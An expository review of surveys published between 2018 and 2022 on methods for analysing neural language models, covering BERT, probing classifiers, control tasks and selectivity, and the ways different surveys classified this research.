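# Surveys of Methods for Analysing Neural Language Models, 2018 to 2022

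## The surveys and the models they studied

A neural language model is a program that learns to predict words from the words around them. Its parameters start as random numbers, and training on a large body of text adjusts them until the predictions are good. Nobody programs grammar or facts about the world into the model. Yet by the late 2010s these models led most benchmarks in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, and researchers began to ask what the models had learned. Some trained small classifiers on a model's internal values. Others searched for single units with a recognisable function, drew heat maps of a model's activity, wrote sentences to test one point of grammar, or altered an input slightly to see whether the answer changed. Between 2018 and 2022, several groups published surveys that classified these methods and reviewed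 their results.

### From word embeddings to BERT

A network can only compute with numbers, so every model of this kind begins by turning words into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A *word embedding* is the vector for one word. Embedding methods of the early 2010s, such as word2vec, learn the vectors from text so that words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors. The vector for "cat" is therefore closer to the one for "dog" than to the one for "invoice". The numbers are hard to interpret. El Zini and Awad (2022), in *On the Explainability of Natural Language Processing Deep Models*, point out that a typical embedding has several hundred dimensions and that words of different types have non-zero values in the same ones, so a high value in any one dimension does not indicate a particular meaning or grammatical form. These early embeddings are also static, so "bank" has the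 same vector whether the sentence is about rivers or loans.

A *recurrent neural network* (RNN) brings in context by reading a sentence one word at a time. After each word it updates a vector, the hidden state:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the embedding of the word at position $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the previous step, and $f$ is a function whose parameters the network learns in training. In the basic design, the hidden state is the network's only record of the earlier words. To prefer "are" to "is" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the network has to carry the plural of "keys" in its hidden state past the singular "cabinet". Simple recurrent networks tend to lose such information over many words. The *long short-term memory* network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, adds gates to address this problem. A gate is a set of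 learned values between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old memory the network keeps, how much of the new word it writes in, and how much it passes on. Most of the language models that researchers analysed before 2019 were LSTMs.

Neural machine translation systems of the mid-2010s joined two recurrent networks. The *encoder* read the source sentence and produced a hidden state for every word, and the *decoder* used those states to write the translation one word at a time. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added *attention* in 2014. Before writing each word, their decoder computes a weight for every source word and takes the weighted average of the encoder's states. These weights are easy to visualise. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) reprints a picture of them from the 2014 paper, in which the words of "European Economic Area" line up with their French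 counterparts even though the French word order is different.

Embeddings, hidden states and encoder outputs are all *representations*, which are vectors that a network computes for a word or a sentence at some layer. In this literature, a *neuron* is one dimension of such a vector or of any other component's output.

The *transformer*, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, does away with word-by-word reading. Each of its layers takes in the vectors of all the words at once and mixes them through *attention heads*. For every word a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then multiplies the query of word $i$ with the key of each word $j$ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

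$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The head's output for word $i$ is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight $a_{ij}$. So the weight $a_{ij}$ is the share that word $j$ has in that head's next vector for word $i$. The layer combines the outputs of its heads and runs the result through an ordinary fully connected network. Skip connections add a component's input back to its output, and a normalization step keeps the numbers in a steady range.

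BERT, which Devlin and colleagues at Google released in October 2018, is a stack of such layers. BERT-base, the smaller of its two original versions, has twelve. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) states that the output of a layer has 768 neurons for each token and the output of a single head has 64. Each layer therefore has twelve heads, and the whole model has 144.

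*A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) describes how BERT represents its input. A tokenizer first splits words into *wordpieces*, so a rare word may become several tokens. For each token, BERT then combines three embeddings, one for the token itself, one for its position and one for the input segment it belongs to. A special token called CLS (for "classification") stands at the start of the input, and its final vector usually serves as a summary of the whole input in classification tasks. Another special token, SEP (for "separator"), divides one segment from the next.

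BERT's training has two stages. In *pre-training*, the model predicts randomly hidden tokens in ordinary text from the words on both sides. For example, it might have to fill the blank in "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table". It also predicts whether one sentence followed another in the original document. Neither task needs human labels, so the supply of training text is practically unlimited. In *fine-tuning*, developers add one or more layers on top of the pre-trained model and continue training on labelled examples of a specific task, such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. A finding about BERT may therefore apply to the pre-trained model, a fine-tuned one, or both.

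BERT's layers produce contextual vectors, so "bank" gets a different vector in every sentence, and that vector carries at least some information about the sentence around it. This made BERT much more interesting to analyse than a static embedding, but also much harder. BERT is an early, small transformer. The chat systems of the 2020s are also transformers, but they are far larger and generate text by predicting the next token, whereas BERT only fills gaps in text. Findings about BERT from 2019 and 2020 may therefore not apply to these later systems.

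### Why analysis became a field

Earlier NLP systems were often less opaque than neural models. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) lists rules, decision trees, hidden Markov models and logistic regression among the older techniques whose workings a person could follow. Many such systems used features that their designers had picked by hand, such as a word's ending, part of speech, lexical class or semantic relation to the verb. A statistical model learned a weight for each feature, and anyone could in principle look up the weights. Belinkov and Glass caution that some older models, such as support vector machines with very many dimensions, were not easy to interpret either.

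An end-to-end network takes in word embeddings and outputs a label or a translation, computing values in between that have no predefined meaning. According to Belinkov and Glass, much of the analysis work tried to discover how these networks capture the linguistic concepts that older systems were given as features. In machine translation, for example, earlier systems based on phrases or syntax had such properties built in. When neural systems overtook them without these built-in properties, Shi, Padhi and Knight asked in 2016 what kind of syntax the encoder had learned on its own, and how much.

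Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, give a legal reason for looking inside models. They cite the European Union's data protection regulation, which has applied since May 2018, and read it as giving people a right to meaningful information about automated decisions. Rogers and colleagues argue that as long as no one knows why BERT works, researchers have few hypotheses about how to improve its design. Others disagreed, holding that performance matters most.

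Text also posed problems that researchers could not solve just by borrowing methods from computer vision, where work on interpreting networks was further along. An image model's input features are pixels, and a viewer can make sense of a highlighted patch of them. A language model's input features are the dimensions of an embedding, and El Zini and Awad observe that an explanation in terms of those dimensions would have no practical use. Highlighting whole words helps only partly, because a word combines grammar, meaning and context, and the highlight does not show which of them affected the result.

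### Forerunners, and a workshop in Brussels

The questions were older than the boom in deep learning. Belinkov and Glass cite Rumelhart and McClelland, who in 1986 built a network that learned to form the English past tense. Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to model how children acquire these forms, so they tracked the network's performance throughout training. They also built a miniature version, with eight input units and eight output units, that was small enough to describe completely, and they could see how particular rules showed up in its weights.

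Jeffrey Elman's work between 1989 and 1991 is closer to later research. Elman trained recurrent networks to predict the next item in artificial sentences and then examined what they had learned. A network that predicted characters had learned something like the notion of a word. Others captured number agreement between subject and verb, or formed word representations that grouped by lexical and syntactic category. Elman plotted a network's activity over time, clustered words by the hidden states they produced, and projected the states onto dimensions that turned out to track whether a sentence was singular or plural. Researchers were still using each of these techniques thirty years later, on networks much larger than was possible in 1990.

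Such studies multiplied in the mid-2010s, and in 2018 they got their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, first held in Brussels on 1 November as part of EMNLP, one of the main conferences in the field. *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* (Linzen, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2018) reports 76 submissions, more than the organisers had expected, and a programme of three keynotes, eight talks and 47 posters. More than 600 people signed up, according to the organisers' later report, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019). Four themes dominated the day: changing the input and watching the effect on performance, decoding readable knowledge from representations, redesigning networks to make them easier to explain, and testing them on simplified or formal languages. Most of the networks studied were recurrent. Two of the submissions in the report dealt with the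 inner workings of the transformer's encoder, about which people then knew very little.

### Nine surveys

Belinkov and Glass posted their survey in December 2018, a few weeks after the workshop. It is the broadest of the nine surveys discussed here, but it does not mention BERT, which had come out two months earlier. Three supplementary tables list 83 different papers. Of the 44 papers on finding linguistic information inside networks, only two have an entry that mentions transformers or self-attention.

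Research on BERT soon became a field of its own, which people called *BERTology*. Rogers and colleagues tried to keep up with it in their survey. Their February 2020 preprint covered a little over 40 studies, and by June there were more than a hundred. The final version covers about 150 and stops there because they had reached the journal's page limit, as they recalled in *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, an article in The Gradient.

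Two of the later surveys each cover a single method. Belinkov's thirteen-page *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews studies that train a classifier on a model's representations to see what it can predict from them. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi review studies of individual neurons.

The other five are about explaining why a model gave the answer it did. Danilevsky and colleagues, at IBM Research, believed their survey was the first on explainable AI confined to NLP. Luo and colleagues, in Sydney, cover only explanations of single decisions. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, include only methods that can be applied after a model is trained. El Zini and Awad, in Beirut, cover word embeddings and the inner layers as well as the final decisions. The latest, *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* by Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), first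 appeared as a preprint in 2022.

| Survey | Date | Scope | Studies covered | Organising question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and Glass | Preprint December 2018, journal 2019 | Analysis of neural networks for language in general | No total stated; 83 papers in the supplementary tables | What linguistic information do networks capture, and where do they fail? |
| Rogers and colleagues | Preprint February 2020, journal December 2020 | BERT | Over 40 at first, over 150 in the final version | What does BERT know, and where does it keep that knowledge? |
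| Danilevsky and colleagues | Preprint October 2020, conference December 2020 | Explanations of model predictions | 50 papers, 2013 to 2019 | How does a model arrive at its result? |
| Belinkov | Preprint February 2021, journal March 2022 | Probing classifiers | No total stated | What can one conclude from a probe that succeeds? |
| Luo and colleagues | Preprint March 2021 | Explanations of single decisions | No total stated | What lies behind this particular decision? |
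| Sajjad and colleagues | Preprint August 2021, journal 2022 | Individual neurons | No total stated | How is knowledge structured within representations? |
| Madsen and colleagues | 2021 | Explanations computed after training | 21 methods in the overview table | How does a method communicate its explanation to people? |
| El Zini and Awad | 2022 | Embeddings, inner workings and decisions | No total stated; over 50 papers that Danilevsky and colleagues lack | Which level of the model does a method explain? |
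| Lyu and colleagues | Preprint 2022, journal 2024 | Explanations of model predictions | Over 110 methods | Does the explanation accurately reflect the model's reasoning? |

Several of these surveys cover work by their own authors. Belinkov, Glass or both wrote nine of the 44 papers in their table on linguistic information. Belinkov also sat on the programme committee of the first BlackboxNLP workshop and co-edited the proceedings of the second (Linzen, Chrupała and colleagues, 2019, *Proceedings of the 2019 ACL Workshop BlackboxNLP*). In Sajjad and colleagues' comparison of methods for analysing neurons, three of the twelve rows are based on papers that one or more of them co-wrote. The BERTology primer takes its illustration of attention patterns from a 2019 study led by Kovaleva, the primer's second author.

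The field was so young that surveys were almost bound to be written by people who had built some of the methods they covered, and people who have built a method tend to know where it fails. But the space a survey gives to a technique depends partly on who wrote the survey, so it should not be taken as a measure of how well the technique works.

Danilevsky and colleagues searched the titles of papers at four major conferences for words such as "explainability" and "transparent", which gave 107 papers. They excluded 57 that were not about how a model reaches its result, and at least two reviewers classified each of the remaining 50. Danilevsky and colleagues acknowledge that the search misses any paper whose title contains none of the words.

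## How the surveys divided the field

Belinkov and Glass sorted the papers they reviewed into five themes and put a few leftover methods in a separate section. Later surveys grouped papers by other principles, so the same study can appear under very different headings from one survey to the next, or be left out.

### The five themes of Belinkov and Glass

The first and largest theme is what linguistic information a neural network captures. Most researchers studied this by training a *probing classifier*, or probe, to predict a property such as part of speech from a frozen model's representations. The second theme is visualization of a network's internal values, for example as heat maps of attention weights. The next two are *challenge sets*, test sets that isolate chosen phenomena instead of sampling ordinary text, and *adversarial examples*, inputs with a slight change that should not alter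 the model's answer but does. The last theme is explaining individual predictions.

Belinkov and Glass sort the studies of linguistic information by method, linguistic property and network component. Classification of some kind appears in 28 of the 42 rows of their table. Some studies used other methods. Voita and colleagues counted how often the attention weights of a translation model agreed with the links between pronouns and the words they refer to. Qian, Qiu and Huang correlated a recurrent network's states with depth in a syntactic tree. Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała compared a speech model's representations of three speech sounds, A, B and X, to see whether X was closer to A or to B. From this they concluded that the lower layers generally hold more information about speech sounds.

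The properties studied include sentence length, word order, morphology, syntax and meaning, as well as the speaker's identity and accent in speech models. The network components studied include word embeddings, hidden states, gates, sentence embeddings and attention weights. Few researchers had examined the components of convolutional networks for text, which read a sentence through a small sliding window.

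Three supplementary tables classify individual papers by such criteria. The table on linguistic information records the component, the property and the method. For example, the row for Shi, Padhi and Knight's 2016 study of translation encoders lists classification as the method, recurrent states as the component, and part of speech, tense and voice among the properties. The table on challenge sets gives each set's task, phenomena, languages, size and method of construction. The table on adversarial examples records whether the attacker needs access to the model's parameters, whether the attack aims at a particular wrong answer, which unit of text it changes and what task the attacked model performs. Visualization and explanation have no table.

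The leftover section contains three kinds of work:

- In *erasure* studies, researchers delete part of a network or its input and measure what happens to the output. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky erased single dimensions of word embeddings and hidden states in 2016 and computed the change in the probability of each label. Some embedding models concentrated information in individual dimensions more than others did, and hidden layers spread it more widely than the input layer.
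- In *word-intrusion* tests, people look for the odd word out in a group. The researchers choose the intruder by its value on a dimension of the embedding, and an embedding counts as more interpretable if people find the intruder more easily. Such tests are expensive when an embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so others proposed automatic substitutes.
- *Formal languages* are sets of strings that follow exact rules, for example any number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Researchers have tested since at least the early 1990s which of these languages a network can learn.

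Erasure seems too important for a miscellaneous section. A successful probe shows that a property is *decodable*, meaning that a classifier can predict it from the representation. But to find out whether the model *uses* the property, researchers have to change or remove it and see whether the output changes. Erasure is a crude *intervention*, a deliberate change to a model's internal values. Belinkov and Glass warn that a network may not use the information a classifier finds in it, and they describe an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues altered hidden states. They did not give interventions their own theme, probably because there were so few in 2018.

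### Structure and behaviour

In July 2020 Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick taught a tutorial at ACL, one of the main conferences in NLP. In their proposal, *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP* (2020), they said they would draw mostly on the 2019 survey, but they reorganised its material around a distinction between structural and behavioural analysis.

In *structural analysis*, researchers take the output $f_l(x)$ of some layer $l$ of a model $f$ for an input $x$ and test what information it contains, mainly with probing classifiers. In *behavioural analysis*, they treat the model as a black box, choosing inputs carefully and inferring from the outputs what the model must represent. In their slides, Belinkov and colleagues argue that an account of how a model works has to fit both kinds of data. They compare the two approaches to the study of human language, where some researchers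 work with speakers' judgements of sentences and others with the brain.

Belinkov and colleagues list several advantages of behavioural tests, including that the tests assume no theory of how a model stores a grammatical feature and that they assess whether the model uses the feature correctly. However, the tests give little insight into how a model solved a task or why it failed, and a failure may come from the training data rather than the model. A weakness of probing is that it measures a correlation between representations and a property, with no direct link to the task the model was trained for.

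In this arrangement, visualization supports structural and behavioural analysis. A researcher can use an interactive tool to form a hypothesis, such as one about a group of neurons, and then check it with a structural or behavioural test. A final part on other methods covers explanations and formal languages.

The categories in the new division overlap too. Adversarial examples appear twice in the slides, once as a design for behavioural experiments and once among the other methods. Interventions appear in the structural part, as a remedy for the limits of probing, although their effect often shows in the model's output. For example, if a researcher changes a neuron and the translation switches from past to present tense, the experiment combines a structural manipulation with a behavioural measurement.

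### Knowledge, location and kinds of explanation

Rogers and colleagues had only one family of models to cover, so they could organise their primer by findings. They start with the knowledge found in BERT, which they divide into syntactic, semantic and world knowledge. Then they discuss where linguistic knowledge is located in its embeddings, attention heads and layers. They treat methods mainly as sources of evidence, and put results from probes, attention weights and fill-in-the-blank tests under the same heading. This makes it easy to look up BERT and syntax, but harder to judge how far to trust a method, because the objections to probing are in a separate subsection.

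Surveys of explanation methods group them by properties of the explanations they produce. Danilevsky and colleagues distinguish explanations of one prediction from explanations of the whole model, and explanations that emerge from the prediction process from those that need an extra step. They also classify explanations by the technique that produces them and by how they are presented to the user. A heat map of attention weights falls under both of these last two headings, because the weights score the importance of features and the heat map presents the scores.

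### One study under four schemes

In 2016 Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg tested whether LSTMs can make a verb agree with its subject when other nouns come between them, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Belinkov and Glass cite this study under two of their themes. Under linguistic information, they report that LSTM language models manage many common cases but need direct supervision for harder ones. Under challenge sets, they cite its dataset of about 1.35 million examples, which the researchers extracted automatically from ordinary text. The study also has a row in both of their tables.

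The tutorial proposal groups the agreement study with probing classifiers, as work on the linguistic information that networks capture. The slides use it as the standard example of a behavioural test based on language modelling. The primer does not include it because it predates BERT, but cites a similar 2019 study of BERT by Goldberg under syntactic knowledge, under layers and in the discussion of model size. Danilevsky and colleagues exclude work that explains a model's behaviour in general, so their scheme does not cover agreement studies.

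| Scheme | Main principle | The 2016 agreement study | A heat map of attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and Glass | Research themes | Linguistic information, and challenge sets | Visualization |
| Belinkov and colleagues | Inside the model or its behaviour | Behavioural analysis | Interaction and visualization |
| Rogers and colleagues | What BERT knows, then where | None; a similar study of BERT appears in three places | Attention heads |
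| Danilevsky and colleagues | Properties of an explanation | None | Feature importance, shown as saliency |

The double entry in the 2019 survey arises because its themes are different kinds of things. Linguistic information is a question, visualization is a technique, a challenge set is a kind of dataset, and explaining a prediction is a goal. A single study can easily have a question, a technique and a dataset, so the themes are not mutually exclusive. Only two of the 83 papers in the supplementary tables appear in more than one table, and both are about agreement. However, much of the overlap is hidden because visualization has no table. Seven papers from the table on linguistic information also appear in the visualization section.

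Belinkov and Glass describe their themes as "prominent research trends" and don't claim that they are separate. They admit that some methods do not fit neatly, and hope that the categories will be "a useful guide for scholars". The overlap makes the guide more useful, since a reader looking for test sentences and a reader looking for results will both find the agreement study. Danilevsky and colleagues instead gave each paper one main label per aspect to keep the presentation simple, but they concede that some papers span several categories, which a single label cannot show.

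A more serious problem is that the table on linguistic information mixes different kinds of evidence. For the agreement study, it lists recurrent states as the component and "likelihood comparison" as one of the methods. A likelihood comparison tests the model's output by checking whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Most other rows rely on a classifier trained on the model's internal values. A model that reliably prefers the right verb must be using something in the sentence, though perhaps a shortcut rather than the grammar. A classifier, however, can find information in the internal values even if the model never uses it. The tutorial's distinction between structure and behaviour separates these two kinds of evidence, so its scheme is better in this respect.

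### Five gaps

Belinkov and Glass end with a list of five shortcomings in the research they had reviewed:

1. Probing had become standard practice without a theoretical foundation, and researchers had not looked closely enough at how the probe's task relates to the task of the original model.
2. Researchers often evaluated their analyses only informally or on a few examples, especially in visualization.
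3. Apart from visualizations, there was little work on explaining predictions, despite growing public demand for explanations of automated decisions.
4. Most of the work was on English, above all in challenge sets, with translation as the exception.
5. Too few challenge sets covered tasks other than machine translation and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

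Their own table supports the last two points. Of its 18 rows, 12 are about translation or inference. Of the 12 rows not about translation, 11 are about English alone, and the other is a study by Gulordava and colleagues of agreement in English, Russian, Hebrew and Italian. The tutorial slides from 2020 still call for challenge sets in more languages and for more tasks. They also return to the problem with probing, and end with the question of how the structure of representations is connected to a model's decisions.

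The complaint about evaluation also remained valid, since Danilevsky and colleagues found that 32 of the 50 papers on explanation they reviewed had no standardised evaluation or only an informal one.

The shortage of work on explanation is harder to judge because it depends partly on how papers are classified. Belinkov and Glass put *saliency* methods, which score how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction, under visualization, while Danilevsky and colleagues count them as explanations. At least four papers that the 2019 survey discusses under visualization, including one by Aubakirova and Bansal on how a network recognises politeness, appear in the 2020 survey as explanations by feature importance. Feature importance was the most common technique in the 2020 survey, accounting for 29 of the 50 papers. Belinkov and Glass made an exception for visualizations when they called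 explanation a neglected area, but a reader who overlooks that exception will think there was less work on explanation than there was.

### What later work adopted

The five themes did not become a standard classification, although several remained in use as separate categories. The clearest case of direct influence is the ACL tutorial, which covered most of the survey's subjects and used its criteria for describing challenge sets. Belinkov was one of the tutorial's three teachers, however, so the overlap is weak evidence that the wider field had accepted the scheme.

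The distinction between structure and behaviour spread further, under varying names. *Fine-grained Interpretation and Causation Analysis in Deep NLP Models* (2021), a proposal for another conference tutorial, mainly uses "representation analysis" and gives "structural analysis" as a synonym. It lists the 2016 agreement study among behavioural studies, but groups it with methods that measure how important an input feature or a neuron is for a prediction. In November 2020 Wallace, Gardner and Singh (2020) devoted a tutorial to explaining the predictions of NLP models, which they presented as one way of understanding a model, alongside probing and dataset analysis. In his Stanford lecture in March 2020, *Analysis and Interpretability of Neural NLP*, Hewitt (2020) used a heading of his own, "Neural networks as linguistic test subjects".

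Shared vocabulary does not prove influence. Popović and Castilho, in *Challenge Test Sets for MT Evaluation*, contrast challenge sets, or test suites, with test sets that reflect how often phenomena occur in natural text. Belinkov and Glass draw the same contrast in their survey, but they trace it to 1996 work by Lehmann and colleagues. Some later researchers adopted a particular criticism from the survey but not its classification. Rogers and colleagues, for instance, cite it for the point that visualization is usually limited to qualitative analysis, often of hand-picked examples.

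Belinkov and Glass (2019) invited others to add missing papers to the tables on their companion website, *Analysis Methods in Neural NLP*, which might have made the tables a shared catalogue of the field. A later copy of the site's files has four more rows on challenge sets and two more on adversarial examples. The table on linguistic information still has 42 rows, and none of them is about BERT.

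## Probing classifiers: the procedure, its controls and the choice of classifier

Belinkov and Glass had found that probing had too little theory behind it. In his later survey of the method, Belinkov assigns a symbol to each part of a probing experiment, which makes it easier to see what a probing score depends on.

### The procedure

A probing experiment starts from a trained network $f$, the original model, which maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$. It learned to do this from the original dataset $D_O$. The researcher then does the following:

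1. Run $f$ on a set of inputs and record the representation $f_l(x)$ at some layer $l$. The parameters of $f$ stay frozen.
2. Label the same inputs with a property $z$, such as the part of speech of each word. The labelled inputs form the probing dataset $D_P$.
3. Train a second classifier $g$, the probe, to predict $z$ from $f_l(x)$.
4. Test $g$ on examples held out from training and report its performance, usually as accuracy.

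Belinkov writes the result as $\text{PERF}(g, f, D_O, D_P)$ because it depends on all four. Published models usually differ in training data as well as design, so one may get a higher probing score than another because of $D_O$ rather than $f$.

In Shi, Padhi and Knight's 2016 study of translation encoders, $f_l(x)$ was the encoder's output and the probe $g$ was a logistic regression. The properties $z$ included the tense of the main verb and the sequence of phrases at the top of the parse tree, such as an adverb phrase followed by a noun phrase and a verb phrase. If the probe can distinguish past from present tense in new sentences, tense is decodable from the encoder's output, even though the translation model was not trained to label it.

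Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, turned this kind of test into a benchmark for sentence embeddings, which are single vectors that represent a whole sentence. It has ten tasks in three groups:

- **Surface:** how many words the sentence has, and which of 1,000 chosen words it contains.
- **Syntax:** whether someone has swapped two neighbouring words, how deep the parse tree is, and which phrases stand at the top of it (the task from Shi, Padhi and Knight).
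- **Meaning:** the tense of the main verb, whether its subject is singular or plural, the same for its object, whether someone has replaced a noun or verb with another, and whether two joined clauses have changed places.

Each task has 100,000 training sentences, split equally among the possible answers. Conneau and colleagues also tried to keep the probe from relying on shortcuts. In the tense task, no main verb form appears in both the training and the test sentences, so the probe cannot succeed just by memorizing that "announced" is a past form. They were not sure that Shi, Padhi and Knight had taken this precaution. For the tree depth task, Conneau and colleagues sampled sentences so that depth was no longer correlated with length.

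Conneau and colleagues ran the tasks on three encoder designs, each trained in seven ways and also left untrained. One of their results suggests that a low score does not always mean the information is missing. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input sentence, so its vector should contain the words. Yet on the word-content task, the probe scored only 17.5% on the autoencoder version of their best LSTM encoder, compared with 88.8% on the untrained version. They suggest that the autoencoder stores the words in a form too complex for their probe to read easily.

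The method had several names in these years. Adi and colleagues used the term "auxiliary prediction tasks" in 2017, and Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema used "diagnostic classifiers" in 2018. Conneau and colleagues called theirs "probing tasks", and in computer vision Alain and Bengio had already called linear classifiers "probes" in 2016. By 2019 and 2020, most papers on the method used "probe" or "probing" and mentioned "diagnostic classifier" only as a synonym, and Belinkov put "probing classifiers" in his title.

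### What a score of 87.8 means

Belinkov imagines an experiment with a score of 87.8. Whether that score is high or low depends on what other methods score on the same task.

The simplest comparison is a majority baseline, which always guesses the most common label. For parts of speech, a fairer baseline gives each word the tag it has most often in the training data. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that this rule tags 89.9% of words correctly in English news text, so a probe that scored 87.8% there would do worse than the baseline.

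Zhang and Bowman also used a random-network baseline, training the same probe on the hidden states of an LSTM whose weights were still at their random starting values. The probe scored about 93.7% on this network and 97.0% on the best trained language model. So most of the score that looks like knowledge of grammar was available without training the language model.

An untrained network has random weights, but each of its hidden states is still a scrambled mixture of the current word and its neighbours. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe did well on this network by recognizing combinations of words and memorizing their tags. They tested this by training probes to identify a nearby word from a hidden state, and the probes were more accurate on the untrained network than on any trained one. The trained networks' lead in tagging therefore cannot come from a better record of the neighbouring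 words. The lead was larger on a harder task with over 1,300 tags, which describe a word's role in the structure of the sentence. On this task, the lookup rule scored 71.6%, the untrained network 85.4% and the best language model 93.1%.

Researchers also need an upper bound on probe performance. According to Belinkov, some estimate human performance, some cite the best published result, and others train a dedicated model on the task without restricting it to frozen representations. The table shows how much the reference points vary. The first three rows are from Conneau and colleagues, with an LSTM encoder trained on English-French translation, and the last is from Zhang and Bowman.

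| Task | Simple baseline (%) | Untrained network (%) | Trained network (%) | Upper bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree depth | 17.9 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 84.0 |
| Number of the object | 50.0 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| Part of speech | 89.9 | 93.7 | 97.0 | none given |

A score of 87.8 would be exceptionally high for tree depth and respectable for object number. For tense, it would be lower than an untrained network's score but higher than the upper bound.

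This odd result has two causes. First, tense is easy to guess because most verbs in a sentence share it. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb has the most common tense of the sentence. Even averaging the static embeddings of the words gives 89.1%. Second, the upper bound is only an estimate, and a probe can exceed it. A parser labelled the sentences automatically, and one of the researchers checked 200 of them and found 85% of the labels correct, with a margin of error of about five points. A probe can also exceed the bound by reproducing the parser's mistakes. Conneau and colleagues attribute to this the very high scores of an encoder that they had trained to output the same parser's trees.

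### Control tasks and selectivity

A random network shows how much a probe can extract without any training of the original model, but not how much of the task the probe learns itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation preserves the whole sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. They therefore looked for a task unrelated to language that a probe can solve only by memorizing.

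Their *control task* for part-of-speech tagging works like this. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, they draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely. Every occurrence of the word then keeps that tag, whatever the sentence. If "dog" happens to draw the tag for a past-tense verb, it is a past-tense verb everywhere. The probe can get this right for words it saw in training, but only if it identifies the word and remembers the arbitrary label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

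$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers of LSTMs. They also built a control task for *dependency edges*, the links from each word to the word it grammatically depends on. In this version, each word draws one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Their results for ELMo's first layer include these:

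| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

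On parts of speech, the linear probe and the large nonlinear one are almost equally accurate, but their selectivities are $97.2 - 71.2 = 26.0$ and $97.3 - 92.8 = 4.5$. The nonlinear probe could have got most of its score by memorizing, and even the linear probe memorizes a good deal. On dependency edges, the nonlinear probe is slightly more accurate with arbitrary rules than with real grammar.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the usual way to restrain a probe. It did not reliably improve selectivity, and in probes with two hidden layers it lowered selectivity on part-of-speech tagging from 4.2 to 3.4. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better and barely reduced accuracy.

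Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. A linear probe tags 97.2% of words correctly from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, so earlier studies had concluded that the first layer was better for tagging parts of speech. But selectivity is 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer preserves the identity of the word more clearly, and that the probe uses this as a shortcut.

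Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words. It is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences, since few sentences occur more than once and a classifier therefore has little chance to reuse a memorized label.

### The argument for the strongest probe

Hewitt and Liang's results seemed to support a common view that probes should be simple, preferably linear. Alain and Bengio had argued that a deep classifier's job is to produce a final representation that a linear classifier can use. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema worried that a complex probe might infer features that the network does not use. One objection to simple probes is that language models are not trained to represent grammar linearly. Another is that a probe can miss information that is very probably there, as the autoencoder shows.

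Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes altogether. They define the aim of probing as estimating *mutual information*, the number of bits that a representation $R$ reveals about a property $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

The entropy $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term directly. But a probe $q$ has a cross-entropy, the average number of bits it needs per label, and this equals the true value plus a penalty for the probe's imperfections:

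$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution of labels given the representation. The penalty, called the KL divergence, is never negative, so a probe can only underestimate the mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter estimate, so limiting the probe makes the estimate worse. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and a representation that encodes the property.

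Pimentel and colleagues also prove an awkward consequence of their argument. BERT almost certainly gives every word in every sentence a different vector, so in principle the sentence can be recovered from its vectors. The vectors must then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would measure only a property of the language, not of BERT. By the same reasoning, an untrained network's vectors would contain just as much information about grammar, provided they were distinct for each sentence.

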